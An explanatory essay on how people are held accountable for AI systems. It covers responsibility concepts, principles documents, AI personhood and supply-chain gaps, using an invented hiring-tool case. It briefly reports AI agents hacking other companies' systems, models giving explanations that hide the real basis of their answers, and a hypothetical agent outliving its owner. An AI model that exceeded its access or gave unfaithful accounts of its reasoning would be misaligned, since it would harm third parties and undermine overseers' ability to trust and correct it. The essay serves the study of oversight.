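# Accountability for AI: how humans are kept responsible, and how responsibility gets lost

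## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Accountability for AI means that identifiable people and organisations have to answer for what an AI system does. They explain how a result came about, someone entitled to judge their part in it does so, and they can face consequences for a bad answer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, now defines an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The subject borrows from moral philosophy, the law of accidents and the study of government. Writers in those fields use overlapping words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

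### Cause, duty, blame, answerability, liability

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart showed that "responsible" has several meanings with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson quotes in her encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but a court found him criminally responsible for negligence.

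To say that someone caused harm is the weakest of these claims, since even a storm can cause harm. If a driver has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and hits another car, she caused the collision, but nobody would blame her for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) deliberately defines causes broadly. A cause need only be a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, and it does not have to be the main cause.

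A duty comes with a role and exists before anything has gone wrong. The night guard at a bank has a duty to check the doors even on nights when nobody tries to break in.

Blame requires more. Suppose the guard forgets, and a burglar empties the safe. The guard deserves blame if he was able to understand and control what he was doing, if he failed to do what his role required, and if that failure contributed to the theft. Porter and colleagues add that he must have been able to reasonably foresee what might follow, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.

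A person is answerable for an action if it makes sense to ask them "why did you do that?" Suppose a man knocks a stranger to the pavement. He may reply that a bicycle was about to hit her, which is a justification, or that a loud bang frightened him, which is an excuse. Either reply may clear him of blame, but he was still the right person to ask. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to explain oneself as the basic kind of responsibility, and thinks theorists preoccupied with blame have undervalued it.

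Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Johnson describes strict liability as applying even to parties with no causal connection to the harm. That seems too strong for the manufacturer, which made the product, and Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability. Johnson's description better fits an employer who has to pay for a wrong that an employee committed.

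These distinctions have practical uses. NHS England advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because hospital staff hear blame and liability in it. Porter and colleagues think this worry is excessive once everyone understands that causing a harm is only one of several conditions for deserving blame for it. The distinctions also clarify, at least for now, in which senses an AI system can be responsible. It can be a cause, and engineers can give it a task. But on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot have a duty, deserve blame or be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. A company can have duties and be liable because the law treats it as a person.

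### Bovens's actor and forum

Accountability needs at least two parties. Much of the writing on AI now borrows its definition of the term from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was concerned with whether anyone could call the European Union's institutions to account. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

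The actor can be one official or a whole organisation. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Most actors face several forums at once, and each applies its own standards, so a court may still object to conduct that satisfies an auditor. The obligation to explain can come from a statute or from custom alone, but the actor must feel bound by it, and publishing information for the general public does not fulfil it. Judgment means that the forum can question the explanation and then approve or condemn the conduct.

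Scholars disagree about the last element, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require possible sanctions, arguing that without them the actor is merely supplying information. Sanctions need only be possible, so a forum that hears a good explanation and does nothing has still held the actor to account. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish yet often secure redress, and because a ruined reputation can hurt as much as a fine.

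This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. Transparency is only a precondition, since publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. A company that posts its test results online has been transparent but may not yet be accountable to anyone. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability comes after. Control is broader than accountability, because people can direct others' conduct with orders or money without anyone having to explain anything.

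The OECD uses "accountability" in a softer sense. Its explanatory page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, describes an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides people's conduct and allows them to explain their reasons, together with action to do better after a bad outcome. This description includes an actor and an explanation but no forum. Translation adds to the confusion, because the word appears in many international declarations but, as Bovens points out, French, Spanish, German and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent that distinguishes it from "responsibility".

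Bovens's pair of actor and forum also has no settled place for the person who was harmed. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party, with courts often arbitrating between the three. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) instead put injured people and their representatives inside the forum. They read Bovens as posing four questions (who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances) and connect his scheme to blame. Someone who is to blame for a harm is nearly always among those who must account for it, but others may have to as well. A corporate officer or a public body that bought a system may have to answer for the harm because of their position, their ability to explain it or their wealth, even though an engineer elsewhere made the mistake.

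The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, guidance from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sets out how an organisation should prepare to be held accountable, under the headings of answerability and auditability. Answerability means that an unbroken chain of people, from the first design to the final output, should be able to justify the result in plain language. Auditability means that the team keeps records of its data, its choices and the people who made them, including those at outside suppliers, in a form that reviewers can follow. For example, when engineers decide which facts about a person a model will take into account, they log who took part and why they chose as they did. The Institute gives this advance work priority over explanations afterwards. Bovens would call only the explanations accountability, though he grants that people who expect questions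 behave differently beforehand.

In one of the Institute's illustrations, a job applicant wants assurance that the software that filtered out her CV was not biased. The people who installed the software check their logs, show that it was fair and explain the result. The example is convenient because the logs clear everyone. If they had shown bias, the people who installed the software would have held the evidence against themselves, and the illustration includes no forum where the applicant could take her case.

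### The life cycle and the people in it

The table divides "from the first design to the final output" into the seven phases of the OECD's definition of an AI system's life cycle. Its list of people comes mainly from *Appendix A* of a risk-management framework by NIST, the US standards agency.

| Stage | What happens | Who is typically there |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Managers set the purpose and requirements | Product managers, funders, experts in the field of use, lawyers |
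| Collect and process data | Staff gather, clean and document data | Data engineers, data scientists, outside data suppliers |
| Build or adapt a model | Engineers train a model or fit an existing one to the task | Machine-learning specialists, developers, outside model suppliers |
| Test | Evaluators check the system against its requirements | Testers, auditors, experts in the field of use |
| Deploy | An organisation puts the system to work | Purchasing officers, system integrators, compliance staff |
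| Operate and monitor | People act on the output and watch for faults | Operators, users, auditors, managers |
| Retire | The organisation takes the system out of service | Managers, operators |

NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, for the same reason that companies do not audit their own books. Boards and senior managers oversee all of this work.

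The phases are less orderly than a table suggests, because they repeat and overlap. With a general-purpose model, which customers can adapt to many tasks, much of the cycle runs twice. One firm plans, trains, tests and releases the model, and another begins again by adapting it. The order is looser still for AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the standard stages for agents but says that agents blur the boundaries between them. Rule-makers focus mostly on the late stages. MIT's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, which used a language model to sort a large collection of governance documents, found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and operation, rather than at data collection.

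### A hiring tool and a rejected applicant

The following case is invented but ordinary. A firm trains a general-purpose language model, and a software company uses it to build a hiring tool that ranks CVs against a job description. An employer buys the tool. One of its recruiters advertises a post, receives 300 applications and interviews the 20 applicants the tool ranks highest. The applicant ranked 140th meets every requirement in the advertisement, but she gets a standard rejection that evening.

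The model firm and the software company are both developers, or "providers" in European law. The employer is the deployer, which means the organisation that puts the system to work in its own activities. The recruiter is the user. The three firms form a supply chain.

The model firm knows what data went into training and how the model did on general tests. It does not know this employer, this vacancy or this applicant. It also has a limited understanding of its own product, since the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The firm can retrain the model, publish more about its weaknesses, or forbid customers to use it for hiring. It earns a fee each time the tool uses the model, and it has commercial reasons to keep what it knows secret.

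The software company's staff know the instructions they gave the model, the scoring scheme and the results of any tests they ran on sample CVs. They probably cannot see the training data. They have the most direct control over the ranking, since they can rewrite the criteria, hide irrelevant details from the model, make the tool display its reasons, or switch to another model. The company earns its money from licence fees, and it sells the tool on the promise that customers will read fewer CVs.

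The employer knows the job and how its past hires turned out. But it never learns how the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot easily tell from its records whether the tool ranked a good candidate 140th. It may also know almost nothing about how the tool works. NIST warns that third-party technology can be opaque, and that the supplier may tolerate risks the buyer would not. Still, the employer chose to buy the tool, and it benefits from cheaper and faster hiring. It can run its own trials, demand information in the contract, require recruiters to read a sample of low-ranked CVs, or stop using the tool.

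The remaining party is the recruiter, who knows the ranking but not the reasons for it. She could open the CV and learn more about the applicant than any of the three firms could. Only she can reverse this rejection, but she cannot change the tool. The tool saves her an afternoon and may keep her manager happy with her pace.

All four caused the rejection, in Porter and colleagues' undemanding sense. Blame is harder to assign, because the recruiter controlled the outcome but had little sign that anything was wrong, and the developers controlled the system but knew nothing about the case. The applicant may not even know that software ranked her. She can write to the employer and get a reply, but this doesn't hold the employer accountable unless a court, a regulator or some other forum can press the question and impose consequences for a poor answer.

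Two difficulties follow. The first is that many people contribute to the system, each with only part of the knowledge and control, which scholars call the problem of many hands. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) fear that accountability for AI will be spread over so many actors that none of them answers for it, or aimed at actors that cannot bear it. The second difficulty is that the result may have been unforeseeable, which could be true even if a single company had done everything. Nobody wrote a rule that ranked this applicant 140th. The model learned from examples how to turn a CV into a score, and tests before release do not reliably predict what such a system will do in use. If none of the four could reasonably have foreseen the result, none of them meets the knowledge condition for blame, and she has suffered what philosophers call a responsibility gap: a harm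 for which blame seems due although no human meets the conditions for it.

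## Why do principles documents insist that humans stay responsible?

Governments, companies and international bodies have published well over a hundred statements of principles for AI since the mid-2010s, and almost all of them include accountability. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent ones and found accountability as a theme in 97% of them and human control of technology in 69%. These counts describe the field around 2019. A document counted toward the 97% if it included a call for audits or for a right of appeal, even if it left open who is responsible for what, and the main texts differ a good deal on that question.

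### How the wording differs

*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), issued by China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, has the bluntest wording. Article 3(V) reads: "Insist that humans are the ultimately responsible entities." The same clause tells everyone involved not to avoid investigations into responsibility or evade their own responsibility. The norms apply to people and organisations that research, supply, use or manage AI. "Management" includes making policy and supervising, so on a plain reading they also cover the officials who regulate AI.

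The committee's 2019 principles, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), had a different emphasis. They have a heading called "shared responsibility" and call for a mechanism to clarify what developers, users and beneficiaries are each responsible for. Including beneficiaries is unusual. In the hiring example, the employer would count as one because it saves money on recruitment, whatever it knew about the software. The 2021 clause mentions only "interested parties" and makes humans in general ultimately responsible.

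The OECD's principle 1.5 makes "AI actors" accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. It does not mention humans. When member countries revised the principles in 2024, they moved two duties into it from the principle on robustness. Actors must keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that they can respond to inquiries, and they must manage risks at every phase of the life cycle. The member countries also added co-operation with suppliers and users. Accountability therefore now involves work before anything goes wrong, though a firm that did little of it could still argue that its role or the state of the art required no more.

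UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Its members agreed that it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" rules out inventing a new kind of legal entity to carry the responsibility. Under the Recommendation, people may choose to rely on an AI system, but the system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Governments should also not give AI systems legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties in law.

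The best-known statement that humans must stay responsible comes from arms control. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. According to principle (b), as reproduced by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across the weapon's whole life cycle. The states conceded little, because they affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, points out that the 2019 version added only one paragraph, on interaction between humans and machines, to a list finished the year before. Article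 36 (2019) calls this paragraph a useful addition but only a placeholder, because it gives no significant guidance on how to ensure human control.

Britain's Ministry of Defence gives a more practical version of the principle in *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, a training card written with its research laboratory. The card says the ministry must clearly establish human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and define how people will exercise control over them. Nobody may deploy or use a system without clear lines of responsibility. Unlike the other texts, the card also specifies when a particular office-holder should refuse responsibility. The person designated as duty holder should not accept it unless satisfied that they can exercise control commensurate with the risks.

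| Text | Who is responsible | Position on machines | If someone breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's principles, 2019 | Developers, users, beneficiaries | Should be controllable | No penalty given |
| China's norms, 2021 | "Humans", with duties for interested parties | Always under human control | No penalty given |
| OECD principle 1.5, revised 2024 | AI actors, according to role | Not addressed | No penalty given |
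| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | People or existing legal entities | No legal personality | Left to national law |
| UN weapons principles, 2019 | Humans who decide on the use of weapons | Cannot take over accountability | Left to international law |
| UK defence principle | Duty holders, with suppliers for some elements | Only humans are moral agents | The system should not enter use |

### Testing the reasons

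In the weapons talks, many delegations held that only humans can comply with the laws of war, according to a summary by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), the treaty's working body on the subject. Human Rights Watch (2016) had told an earlier meeting that a robot could not be liable because machines cannot be punished. It was more pessimistic than the delegations, expecting operators, programmers and manufacturers to escape liability too, unless one of them had used the weapon intending to commit a war crime.

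Human Rights Watch was right that the premise does not by itself establish human responsibility. A machine's inability to answer for an attack does not show that any human deserves blame for it. This also explains why principle (b) forbids transferring accountability to a machine, which would seem unnecessary if such a transfer is impossible. People can still hand a decision to a machine and leave no one accountable for it, and the principle is best read as a warning against setting things up that way.

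The premise has also weakened since 2016. A chatbot that ranks a CV 140th will give fluent reasons if asked, but those reasons may have little to do with how it produced the ranking. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a forum would need a way to check the explanation against what happened inside the system.

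Whether anyone can punish a machine depends on what the punishment is for. A court could freeze an AI agent's account to pay a victim, or cut off its network access to prevent more harm, even if the agent feels nothing. Deterrence would require an agent that changed its behaviour in response to the threat. Retribution seems out of place for a machine, but the same is true of companies, which have no body to imprison, and courts fine them anyway. The argument that machines can't be punished is therefore a fairly strong reason not to blame them, but a rather weak reason to rule out legal remedies against them.

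Another argument is that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. Republican senator Josh Hawley made this argument at a September 2026 hearing covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said that AI agents are a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible.

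The senator's example simplifies the psychology. In their review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more self-critically mainly when they know before making up their minds that they will have to justify themselves. It also helps if their audience is well informed, has views they cannot guess, and cares about how they reached the decision. People who can guess what the audience wants tend to provide it. The recruiter in the hiring example answers to a manager who cares about pace, so more accountability of that kind would probably make her work faster.

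Blame also has to reach somebody who could have prevented the harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a standard problem in machine learning, where a system made of many parts improves only if the correction reaches the part that made the mistake. If an agent combines one company's base model, another's additional training and a third's data, the correction may reach nobody. The care argument therefore supports the British rule about duty holders much better than it supports the statement that humans in general are responsible, and it doesn't support blaming whoever happened to be nearest.

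People who are harmed are also owed an answer from someone. In *Who's in control of your business?* (Vincze, 2026), a company founder argues that ordinary people cannot be expected to work out whether a person or a machine made a harmful decision, so they need institutions that can explain what happened and accept responsibility. This is the most robust reason because it doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. The employer can owe the rejected applicant an explanation even if all four parties behaved reasonably. But it supports less than the documents' writers want. It gives her an organisation to question, and that organisation may be unable to explain the ranking. The principles don't help her much either. The OECD, for example, wants actors to be able to respond to inquiries but doesn't give anyone a right to make one.

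The remaining reason is suspicion, and it seems to me the one that drives much of the drafting: "the computer decided" is too convenient.

 

Vincze says that neither "system said so" nor blaming a vendor is a defence. A class action in San Francisco is already testing this. It accuses OpenAI of breaking a computer-fraud law after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

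Sometimes, though, the excuse is legally sound. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human perpetrators in mind. If no person intended the intrusion, a prosecutor may have nobody to convict, regardless of the principles. The excuse can be morally sound too. The recruiter who says she had no sign of anything wrong with the ranking may be telling the truth. A rule that never allows this excuse holds some people responsible for harm they could not have prevented. That can be defensible when a company pays compensation, but it is much harder to defend when it means blaming an employee.

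### Should some machines be legal persons?

The law already treats many nonhuman things as persons, and the European Parliament once considered adding robots. In a February 2017 resolution, it asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. But in the same resolution, the Parliament noted that responsibility must lie with a human, at least for the time being.

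In 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics wrote an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what robots could do, and they found no suitable legal model. A robot with a status like a human being's might acquire human rights such as dignity, and one with a status like a company's would need people behind it to represent and direct it. *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) had raised a more practical worry, that firms could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A firm could assign a risky activity to a robot with no money, and the victim would win a judgment against a defendant that could not pay. The European Parliament dropped the idea, and in October 2020 it called for any new liability rules to begin by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality.

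UNESCO's first draft, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Legal personality & AI systems*, also ruled out giving AI systems legal personality. The post's writer thinks the aim was to stop people and companies from escaping liability when an AI system fails, but objects that the wording would also prevent a legal entity run entirely by software. The writer suggests that a company is itself an artificial agent.

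Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most developed case for AI personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical purposes, and they set aside whether an AI system is conscious or rational. In their view, a society can grant some of these rights and duties without the rest, for example by making an agent open to sanctions without letting it vote. They say the agent needs to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences.

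Leibo and colleagues take their model from maritime law, under which a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owner does not appear. The rule exists because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, not because anyone thinks a ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there is no person to hold responsible. A court that could treat the agent as a defendant could seize its funds or order its software "arrested".

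Leibo and colleagues think the obvious alternative, requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, would fail in two ways. The sponsor may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision, and the sponsor may die or be impossible to trace. For agents that do have an owner, they suggest adapting the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business and that capped the owner's liability. The modern version would be registered capital or insurance for each agent.

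If a sponsor can avoid liability by pleading lack of control, the fault is in the liability rule, and a legislature could fix it by making sponsors pay regardless. Compulsory insurance does not require personhood either, as car insurance shows. The comparison with ships is also weaker than it first looks. A ship is valuable and sits in one harbour at a time, whereas software is easy to copy, so arresting one copy may achieve nothing. A claimant can also usually sue the shipowner as well as the ship, while the Parliament's electronic person was itself meant to pay for the damage.

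The remaining case is an agent with no traceable owner. Some company is still renting it servers, and a government could order that company to switch the agent off without making it a legal person. Personhood would add a defendant with money from which a court could compensate the victim. That would be useful if such agents became common, as Leibo and colleagues expect. It is a reason to allow claims against agents whose owners can't be found, but it doesn't justify releasing identifiable owners from responsibility. Personhood limited in this way would conflict with UNESCO's text but not with the OECD's, and arguably not with China's, since a human could remain ultimately responsible for an agent that also paid its own debts.

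Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Both laws also deny it to animals and features of the natural environment, which suggests that the legislators were thinking about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes at least as much as about software. The laws prevent an AI system from becoming a defendant, but they do not specify which human should be the defendant instead.

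### Which humans, and who enforces it?

"Humans" in these texts can mean three different things. The Chinese norms use *renlei*, a collective word for human beings that can also mean humankind. Read that way, the clause places people above machines, and it would be true even if no particular person were ever held responsible. Identifying who is responsible is left to the next sentence, on defining the responsibilities of interested parties. The UNESCO text allows companies and other legal entities to be responsible, so a firm with no money and one absent director can satisfy "human responsibility". The British principle comes closest to meaning named individuals, because it relies on a designated duty holder.

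A rule that covers firms has advantages, because a company can usually pay more than an employee and remains after employees leave. But such a rule weakens the claim that being human is what matters. It makes sense to hold a firm responsible because a court can summon its directors, take its assets and change what it does. A company run entirely by software would still be a legal person, but it would lack most of those advantages.

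Most principles documents lack any means of enforcement. The translators of the 2021 Chinese norms, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, note that the document neither specifies how it will be enforced nor mentions punishments, although China has since issued separate measures on ethics review. The norms' instruction not to evade investigation therefore depends on someone else deciding to investigate. UNESCO's negotiators were also open about the limits of their text. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) includes preserving the effectiveness of "this non-binding instrument" among its criteria for amendments. In Bovens's terms, these documents describe the actors in detail but leave it to others to provide the forum that holds them to account.

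The most prominent recent commitment has the same gap. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

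The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes four layers in the accord. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models during training and use, including controls against unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them. That committee could be a forum for holding the company's managers to account, since a board can question and dismiss them. The accord provides no comparable forum for the company as a whole. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House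 announced no enforcement mechanism.

Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Whether either body could act as an accountability forum for the companies would depend on its powers.

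Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Critics doubt that companies will police themselves while racing one another. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the Senate hearing, warned against relying on voluntary commitments that might be "empty declarations". Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

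The accord might still gain some legal force by accident. Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could be a basis for holding AI companies to account. A company that publicly promises independent audits and then skips them might be deceiving its customers. The commission would have to be willing to bring the case, and Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

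David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The responsibility they accepted was a duty to take precautions. None of the four layers deals with compensation or gives an injured person anyone to complain to. Each company's duty also covers only "its own technology". In the hiring example, the model firm could keep its promise in full and the applicant could still be rejected because of a scoring scheme that another company built on the firm's model.

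## How does responsibility get lost between developers, deployers and users?

Promises that cover only a company's own technology leave gaps between companies. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar gap between government officials in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and named it the problem of many hands. He argued that because so many officials contribute to a policy, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to assess each person individually, asking whether their acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. On this test, nobody is excused merely because other people contributed too. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that condemns ministers for things they could not have known about, and blaming the whole department, because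 that lets each official in it escape blame.

Thompson also proposed changes to organisations. According to *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, these include adding bodies with a duty of oversight and dividing conflicting responsibilities between different parties. At the software company in the hiring example, the manager with a sales target would not also decide whether the tool was accurate enough to sell. Such measures are easier to apply inside one organisation, such as a ministry, where officials answer to a minister whom a parliament can summon. They are harder to apply across the model firm, the software company and the employer, because the three have no boss in common.

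### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three barriers to accountability: bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. In 2022, she revisited all four with Cooper and colleagues to ask what machine learning had changed.

Ordinary software already had the problem of many hands. No single person at a company makes every decision, separate teams write separate parts, and the finished program depends on other companies' programs and hardware. In machine learning, a different group may handle each stage of the life cycle, and a bias that enters with the data can grow from one stage to the next. Developers also build on models trained by other companies, each the work of many people. "The model firm" in the hiring example might therefore be several hundred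 employees and a long list of data suppliers.

Programmers have long treated bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse was often a ploy in 1996 but is more plausible now, because a statistical model will always make some mistakes. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, its developers can say they expected some errors. If its accuracy falls well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug. The software company could likewise tell the rejected applicant that every ranking tool misplaces somebody. That would be true, but the company's managers decided what error rate was good enough to sell. Tools also improve, so a mistake that nobody could have caught five years ago may be careless today if an easy test for it now exists.

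Blaming the computer deflects responsibility because people who have found one explanation for an injury tend to stop looking for others. Today, companies often blame mathematics. When critics found bias in Northpointe's risk-assessment tool, the company pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible. This was correct, but it did not explain why the company had chosen one definition over another. Developers can also blame randomness. Training the same model on the same data in a different order can produce a noticeably different tumour detector, so it is easy to put a missed tumour down to chance, even though somebody decided how many versions to train and which one to release.

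Nissenbaum used "ownership without liability" to describe how software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while refusing to pay for the damage those products caused. Companies still do both, and some refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems because they consider the contents trade secrets. Cooper and colleagues add that firms can now blame the human user as well as the computer, and cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

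### Knowledge that stays with one firm

The organisations involved are hard even to count. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 makers of large models and ran automated searches for public documents about their dealings. A language model extracted the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company blogs. The resulting map has about 9,700 organisations, of which about 4,500 appear at least three times. It covers investors, partners and competitors as well as suppliers, so any single product involves far fewer. It also omits private deals, so an outsider trying to trace one hiring tool's suppliers might not find them there.

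As the hiring example showed, the organisations in a chain know different things. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which examines four regulatory systems, the lawyers Reed, Austria and colleagues explain that companies may not share what they know about a risk for commercial reasons, or may not realise that they have created one. Deployers also keep information from developers. A computer science professor interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues said that a company's use of AI is almost a trade secret, because it reveals the market the company is aiming for.

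Suppose that testers at the model firm notice that the model gives lower marks to text by people writing in their second language. They record this in an internal report but don't consider its effect on CVs, because no customer has told them about a hiring tool. The software company never sees the report and builds its ranking tool without knowing about the weakness. When the applicant complains, both companies can truthfully say that they did not know the tool had this problem.

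Blame depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, so splitting the knowledge in this way can leave no one to blame for the harm. But how far ignorance excuses a firm depends on how hard it tried to find out. The software company knew it would be ranking people, and it could have asked the model firm about known biases or tested for them with a few hundred CVs. A firm that avoids asking because the answer might be inconvenient has a much worse excuse than one that asked and got a misleading reply.

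### Risks that appear only in combination

Sometimes nobody has a report to withhold. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and remain invisible until somebody uses the whole system.

In the hiring example, the model might slightly favour long, detailed CVs, which would hardly matter in most of its uses. The software company's scoring scheme gives a point for each relevant skill an applicant lists, which looks sensible but means that long CVs gain twice. The employer interviews 20 people out of 300, so a modest disadvantage is enough to rule someone out. The applicant submits a one-page CV, as careers advisers often recommend, and comes 140th. The model had passed the model firm's tests, the scoring scheme had passed the software company's tests, and the employer's shortlist was a normal length.

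*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to trace such a result back to its cause. One system's output often becomes another's input or training data, and many different inputs can lead to the same output. A rank of 140 could come from a biased model, a crude scoring scheme or an unimpressive CV. Investigators can learn more by running the same CV again with a different model, then with a different scoring scheme, and seeing which change affects the rank. For this they need the versions that were in use when the CV was ranked, and often no firm has a reason to keep all of them.

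Testing the whole system beforehand would be better. The software company is the natural choice to do this because it joined the model to the scoring scheme, but only the employer knew that it would stop reading after the 20th name. Unless a contract or a law makes one of them responsible for the testing, each can reasonably assume that the other has done it.

### Engineers who answer for their own module

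For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but thought that preventing it was the job of someone else, usually at another point in the supply chain.

An interviewee who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then used to make gun barrels. He did not see how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun." Another engineer, who built demonstrations of machine translation from open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. The technical lead at a virtual-reality company with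 defence clients worked closer to the customer, but was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without understanding how each one works. Large projects would be nearly impossible without modularity, but it also leads engineers to think that what happens outside their module is not their concern. Employers reinforce this view. One interviewee said that his working week included no time for thinking about responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

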